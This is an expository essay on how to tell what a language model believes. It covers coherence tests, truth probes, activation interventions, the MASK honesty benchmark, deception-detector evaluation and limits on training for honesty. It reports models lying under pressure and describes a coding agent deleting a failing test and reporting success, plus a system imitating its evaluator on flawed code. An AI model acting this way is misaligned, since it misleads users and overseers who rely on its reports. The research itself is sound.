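Carol's probabilities conflict at a single moment, so her problem involves no new evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) divides such conflicts into three kinds. A model may give the same event different probabilities under different descriptions, as Pierre might with Londres and London. It may rate an event as less likely than a narrower event that it includes, as people did with Linda. Or the probabilities it gives to an event happening and not happening may not add up to 1.

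Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for every possible Dutch book at once. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that the ranges can express. Then they calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the return falling in one or the other. This is a smaller version of Carol's mistake.

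The incoherence score is the guaranteed profit per dollar of tickets. It also equals the smallest margin within which all the probabilities can be adjusted to make them coherent. Carol's score is $2/$30, or 0.067, and moving each of her probabilities by 6.7 percentage points would be enough. The models' average scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The worst model was therefore about three times as incoherent as Carol, and the best about one-thirtieth as incoherent. The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, though accuracy varied far less than coherence. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150% tomorrow would be perfectly coherent.

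GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. One of the most damaging remarks was that the user had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the incoherence wasn't random variation, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Fragmentation roughly predicts this, if each separate question draws on its own body of belief and a joint question makes the model reconcile them. The result could also mean that the model had no settled probabilities and worked out a consistent set only when it was given all the questions together. Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs.

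## What this means for reading a model's insides and judging its honesty

Because a model's responses may not match its beliefs, researchers look for the beliefs in its activations instead. They usually do this with probes, the small classifiers also used in the maze study and the work on implanted facts. Deciding whether a probe's output reflects what the model believes still requires a criterion of belief.

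### What a probe learns from its labels

To train an ordinary probe, researchers run many sentences through the model, record the activations and label each sentence true or false. Training then finds a pattern in the activations that separates the true sentences from the false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to scanning people's brains while they consider a claim to work out whether they believe it. To build such a scanner, researchers would first have to learn what some volunteers believed from what they said and did.

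Researchers who study language models usually label sentences as true or false and assume that the model believes the true ones and disbelieves the false ones. This is reasonable for "Paris is the capital of France", but mostly because the model answers yes whenever anyone asks. When the model is mistaken about a sentence, the label doesn't match its belief. If a model has false beliefs about 50 of 1,000 labelled sentences, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score only 95%, and a probe with a higher score would be reading something other than its beliefs.

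Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes of this kind in 2023 and got high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about as good as guessing. This happened even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

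Researchers can easily add negations to a dataset, but they have a much harder time separating truth from properties such as "true and easy to check online" or "accepted by most scientists", because the facts they can label with confidence tend to have all of these properties.

### Burns's consistency rule

In 2022 a method appeared that needed no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that whatever a model uses to represent truth should obey logic, and that few other things in its activations would. Their method works like this:

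1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average for all "Yes" statements from the first and the average for all "No" statements from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Look for a direction in the activations, which is a weighted sum of the units' values, and convert it into a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" statement is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" statement is true. Choose the direction that makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

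L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the question is whether the bridge is closed, and the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". Then L = (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it gave 0.5 to both, L would be 0.25. Swapping the original values, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, also gives 0.05, so the rule doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test questions and reported the better one. They also described how sentences joined by "and", which are true only if both parts are, could in principle show which labelling is right.

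The rule assumes the consistency part of the entailment criterion, which is that a model that believes φ doesn't also believe "not φ". A method that searches for consistent directions is badly suited to detecting contradictory beliefs in a model, though we have seen that careful people hold such beliefs and that models give contradictory answers.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Another test put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method seemed to detect something that the model still represented but no longer gave in its answers. The wrong examples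 had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

Herrmann and Levinstein later found that this method also failed when they reworded sentences with negations, and they argued that too many properties satisfy its rule. Like truth, the property "most Westerners believe this" generally holds for either a statement or its denial, but not both. Even a direction that gave 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" on an arbitrary half of the questions, and the reverse on the other half, would have a perfect L of 0. They note that *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes a similar argument. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies a possible problem with the method's second step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, which is their endings, but the next most prominent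 difference may not be knowledge either.

### Four requirements for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that no single test is enough. They proposed four requirements, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief.

| Requirement | What it demands | Nearest behavioural criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What the probe reads is mostly true where the model should know the answer | Explanation: true beliefs help explain why the model succeeds |
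| Coherence | The readings are consistent, survive rewording and extend to sentences joined by "and" or "or" | Entailment |
| Uniformity | One way of reading works for cities, numbers and every other subject | Explanation: one set of beliefs has to account for behaviour as a whole |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to work out what to write | Action |

Herrmann and Levinstein defend accuracy as a starting requirement for belief, even though a criterion of belief should pick out false beliefs as readily as true ones. Someone learning an unknown language from its speakers starts by assuming that they are right about whether it is raining, and only later attributes mistakes about monetary policy to them. Dennett's rule of ascribing to a system the truths that matter to it works the same way. But accuracy can't help on questions where nobody can check the answer, and those are the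 questions on which people most want to know what a model thinks.

Requiring a probe's readings to be coherent may be too strict. A probe should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and one that didn't would be useless. But Pierre gives different verdicts on Londres and London because he doesn't know they are the same city, and he still counts as having beliefs. If a model were in his position, a probe that read its beliefs correctly would look incoherent.

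Uniformity has the weakest connection to behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many theories of belief don't require a single internal representation, and they want one mainly because it would be useful. A probe that works for every subject could read beliefs on questions nobody knows how to label. The early evidence was discouraging, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A model might track truth with different machinery for different subjects. It could still have beliefs by any of the five criteria, but no simple probe would find them all.

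To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change it and observe what happens. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, and then pushed its activations along the direction thought to run from true to false. If such changes reliably make the answers worse, the model was probably using that direction. It is harder to say how a belief should affect a model's behaviour in general. A model that wants to inform people and one that wants to deceive them both do better with true beliefs, but they write different things. This is the old difficulty with the action criterion, which an observer can't apply without knowing what the system wants.

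Assertion and assent aren't in the table, but they still play a part, because researchers choose the labels partly by what models reliably answer yes to, and the outputs in Marks and Tegmark's test were answers to questions.

Herrmann and Levinstein turned to models' internals partly because models gave observers so little behaviour to go on. Models couldn't be paid for winning a bet, and they didn't make long-term plans. The lack of long-term plans is a weaker reason now that models run programs and work through long tasks, and Smolin and Wilder have since got usable degrees of belief from models' answers alone.

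### Do internal states drive the answers?

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) set out to test one item on a list of possible indicators of consciousness, but most of its experiments examine whether something belief-like inside a model guides what it says. The paper defines a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to a prompt and guides the response, and it states that the model need not hold the belief to be true.

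In their main example, the prompt claims that the capital of France is New York and then asks what the capital is. The model reasons in writing before it answers. To measure how strongly "Paris" is present, the researchers take the activations from one layer at one point in the reasoning and insert them in place of the "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". The score is 1 if the model's output mentions Paris and 0 if it doesn't. The dominance of Paris is the average score over many layers and points. If "Paris" scored 0.60 and "New York" 0.25, the difference would be 0.35 in favour of the truth.

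These were the typical differences on factual questions for two of the three models tested. A positive number favours the true answer.

| What comes before the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from the Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
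| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Merely mentioning New York has a small effect, so the words themselves don't fully explain the large effect of the false claim. The encyclopedia also influenced both models more than Reddit did.

To find out whether these states cause the answer, the researchers strengthened the representation of the answer the model hadn't chosen while it was reasoning, and stopped just before it answered. Across two tasks and both models, this shifted the model's preference toward that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The preference can shift without the answer changing, but in a further check the intervention changed final answers even when the researchers kept the written reasoning the same. Adding noise or an unrelated concept had no similar effect.

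That is good evidence that the internal states drive the answers, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs. "New York" was strongest when the prompt told the model to defer to the user, and a person who follows such an instruction doesn't come to believe that New York is the capital of France. In Bratman's terms, she accepts it for the purpose of the conversation. It is still a belief by the researchers' definition, so they tested something close to Perlis's use-belief and did not test accuracy or coherence.

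They also tested whether models can report these states. After seeing 30 labelled examples, each of two models predicted whether an answer's dominance in its own reasoning was low, medium or high. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and each predicted its own states better than the other's. So asking a model about its internal states gives some information, but the answers aren't reliable.

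### How MASK fixes a belief before it tests for lies

Someone lies when she says what she believes to be false, so a test for lying needs a criterion of belief, and the choice of criterion can change the result. The delivery planner tells the dispatcher that the bridge is closed and sends a van across it. If we judge the planner's beliefs by what it assents to, its answer was honest and the route was a mistake. If we judge them by how it acts, it believes that the bridge is open and has told the dispatcher something it doesn't believe.

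Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, chose assent with a check for consistency. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided that this answer fits its answers to related questions. MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020 (11.4%). The test has four steps:

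1. Give the model a situation in which it has a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement for a client with an interest in the matter, and record what it says.
2. Ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If the proposition calls for yes or no, ask two indirect questions as well.
3. Have another language model work out which answer each reply commits the model to. A remark like "some people say" commits it to nothing.
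4. If the neutral answers conflict or the model doesn't know, record that it has no belief. Otherwise, count a lie whenever the statement under pressure contradicts the belief.

The last step does not depend on whether the belief is true. A model that wrongly thinks the poverty rate was 15%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Earlier tests often confused accuracy with honesty, which made large models look more honest because they know more. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

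The scoring favours models without settled beliefs. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies among all examples, and a model with no belief about a proposition can't lie about it. A model that has consistent beliefs on 60 of 100 propositions and lies on half of them scores 70%, while a model that has consistent beliefs on 90 and lies on half of them scores 55%. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency check more often, so the scoring could account for some of their apparent dishonesty. The researchers also computed a score that leaves out the cases without a belief, which is a fairer way to compare models' tendency to lie.

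The MASK Benchmark checked its labels against GPT-4o's self-reports. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, the researchers tried to take it out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been honest. Its self-report agreed with the MASK label 83.6% of the time.

In one of MASK's six kinds of example, the prompt supplies the facts that the model is to lie about. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that for these examples, MASK doesn't elicit the model's belief but assumes the model believes the facts in the prompt.

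### Speech and action in a conversation

A MASK prompt of that kind casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows there has been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which told the President that everything was secure. MASK would classify this as a lie. But Gemini also described its own straight posture and calm face, as a novelist would. When asked who was most likely to have written prompts like those in MASK, it very often named AI safety researchers or engineers. When told to stop role-playing, models almost always returned to their real identity.

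The three researchers got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even when they tried to talk it out of the role, and gave way only to strong counter-evidence or to prompts close to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's training. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but honest. Comparing either reply with what Gemini says in other conversations would classify it as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that either was one.

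They wanted to test deception detectors, which requires examples that everyone agrees are deceptive or honest. They argue that we don't have enough of these, for roughly this reason:

1. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and wants.
2. To infer beliefs from actions, an observer has to know what the speaker wants, and nobody knows this about a language model as well as about an animal.
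3. With people, the most convincing evidence of deceit is an action that contradicts what they say. In a plain conversation, everything a model does is also something it says.
4. So an observer can easily catch a model contradicting itself, but may have no way to tell which statement expresses its belief.

Ren and colleagues could answer that the neutral reply deserves more trust because the model had no reason to lie when giving it. We treat people this way, and the approach seems right for plain facts such as the poverty rate. But it assumes that the model has the same belief in both conversations, which the Qwen example puts in doubt.

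Deception is easier to detect in models that use tools. Suppose a coding agent reports that a program passes all its tests, but the record shows that it deleted the one test that failed. The deletion makes little sense unless the agent was acting on the belief that the test failed. Plain conversation lacks this kind of action to apply the action criterion to, and Smith and colleagues suggest that it may be mostly unsuitable for producing clear cases of deception.

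But tools don't settle what the agent was trying to do. It may have learned in training that deleting a failing test earns a reward, without considering what anyone would conclude from its report. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. The dog may have a theory about its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit. An observer could test the agent in the same way, for example by telling it that the reviewer will compare the tests before and after. If it still deletes tests and reports success, it probably isn't reasoning about the reviewer.

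Smith and colleagues also considered two shortcuts. One is to implant a belief by training, so that researchers don't have to guess what it is. They still have to check that the implant worked, using the same tests as for any other belief. The other is to read the model's intention from its written reasoning. Smith and colleagues thought this was sound for the models of 2025, which could hardly carry out a complicated deception without writing it down. It becomes less reliable as models get better at reasoning without writing.

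### The impossibility of guaranteeing honesty by feedback

Developers might prefer to train a model to be honest in the first place. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this approach has limits. They study how to train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers can't observe. In one example, a system reads temperature, rainfall and wind from weather reports, and people want to ask it whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded.

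They describe the world as a diagram of variables and the causal links between them. The system has its own version of the diagram, which may be wrong, and its beliefs are the probabilities in that version. An answer y to a question about the variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the system's best guess, that is, if for every other possible value y′

Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the system observes),

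with the probabilities taken from the system's own diagram. By this definition, a system that thinks sun 40% likely, cloud 35% and fog 25% is honest when it says "sun", though it thinks that answer is more likely wrong than right.

The main result rests on these assumptions:

- The system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, the questions are unambiguous, and the system makes no mistakes about what it observes.
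- An evaluator rewards the answers that it thinks most likely to be true. It is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation that training doesn't cover.
- Training depends only on behaviour, and is indifferent between systems that all do as well as possible in the training situations.

The proof compares an honest system with one that predicts what the evaluator would say. Suppose engineers train a system to judge whether code is correct.

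1. During training, the engineers judge every piece of code correctly, so the right verdict and the engineers' verdict are always the same.
2. A capable system that reports its own best guess therefore earns the full reward, and so does one that reports what the engineers would say.
3. Training that looks only at the reward can't prefer one to the other, so it may produce either.
4. Later, someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers. The honest system calls it faulty. The other calls it correct, because the engineers would.

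The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, because every fully capable system then imitates the evaluator. Another, more encouraging theorem is that a system's honest answers are exactly the true ones once it is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, but no one can always check which answers are true. Both theorems also require some technical conditions, including that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward.

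The impossibility result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will succeed, but doesn't give the probability that it will fail. It also leaves open the possibility that the system's design or the learning method favours honest systems over imitators that earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues also suggest basing part of the reward on what researchers find inside the system, which the theorem wouldn't cover.

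That last proposal needs a probe that reads beliefs correctly on questions whose answers nobody can check. Behaviour can't confirm that the probe does so, because a system that calls flawed code correct may be an honest system that missed the flaw or an imitator that found it. The developers would have to trust that a probe tested on easy code still works on hard code, so uniformity matters a great deal in practice, whether or not belief requires it.

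### Which entity believes

All these tests compare several outputs and treat them as coming from one believer. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that this believer is a virtual entity tied to the thread of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. He calls what it holds "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether they are real beliefs.

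Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the thread with several alternatives, including the model itself and what they call a virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation, whichever machines run it. An instance differs from a thread when a company switches a conversation from one model to another halfway through. The new model receives the text so far but not the activations that the old model had stored. In an experiment they cite, Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, whereas Chalmers would say it contains one.

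Beckmann and Butlin add two views based on personas, which are stable characters with their own beliefs, values and traits. Most chatbots normally speak as a helpful assistant, but long conversations can draw a model into another persona, such as one that insists it is conscious. On one view, the believer is a persona within a single conversation, and on the other, it is the machinery in the model that produces that persona in every conversation where it appears. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and edited only the stored activations from its earlier replies. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a "language model".

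These views disagree about when two conflicting outputs have the same source.

| The believer is | Two conversations, same model and persona | One conversation, the persona changes | One conversation, the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | One believer | One believer | Two believers |
| The virtual instance | Two believers | One believer | Two believers |
| The thread | Two believers | One believer | One believer |
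| A persona in one conversation | Two believers | Two believers | Two believers |
| A persona wherever it appears in the model | One believer | Two believers | Two believers |

Conflicting statements are a contradiction only if they come from the same believer, and even then the believer may have changed its mind. A model that calls the Earth round in one conversation and flat in another contradicts itself only if the believer is the model, or a persona that appears in both. If the model calls the Earth round and then, after twenty turns of argument in the same conversation, calls it flat, someone who thinks the believer is the virtual instance can say that one believer changed its mind.

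Some evidence suggests that a model's weights carry beliefs which its roles modify. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports training ten models on immediate reactions that stem from a single belief. The models' other choices also shifted towards that belief, and the shift was 44% to 88% as large in roles that the training hadn't used. To describe such a belief accurately, an observer would need to attribute it to the model and also record how it varies between roles.

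A model can also give the same answer in two conversations without holding the same belief in both. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) counts two states as the same belief only if they lead to the same answers now and would still do so after the same new evidence. An ideal reasoner would give a list of 64 observations and a summary of their totals equal weight. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters treated a summary as worth a few dozen observations whether it reported 8 or 64. If such a model says "70%" in two conversations, its answers may therefore differ once the same new evidence is added to both.

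A model's persona may affect probes more than the conversation does. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 finding by Lampinen and colleagues that the direction in a model's activations that marks a claim as true or false depends on the persona. A probe trained while the model speaks as the assistant may still work on another persona, but indicate what that persona takes to be true. In that case, the probe couldn't be used to catch the persona lying by checking its claims against the assistant's beliefs.

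MASK is open to the same doubt, because it asks for the belief in one conversation and tests for the lie in another. If each conversation is a separate believer, MASK compares one believer's statement with another's belief, and a mismatch isn't a lie. Its defenders can point to work, also cited by Beckmann and Butlin, in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal marking of truth changed little. That marking changed much more when training made a model broadly malicious. MASK's comparison is fair if a pressure prompt only gives the model a part to play, because the assistant still holds the belief that the statement contradicts. It may not be fair if the prompt brings out a different persona. A tester can avoid part of the problem by asking for the belief later in the same conversation, as Ren and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But a question that takes the model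 out of its role may also bring back the assistant, when it was the other persona that made the statement.
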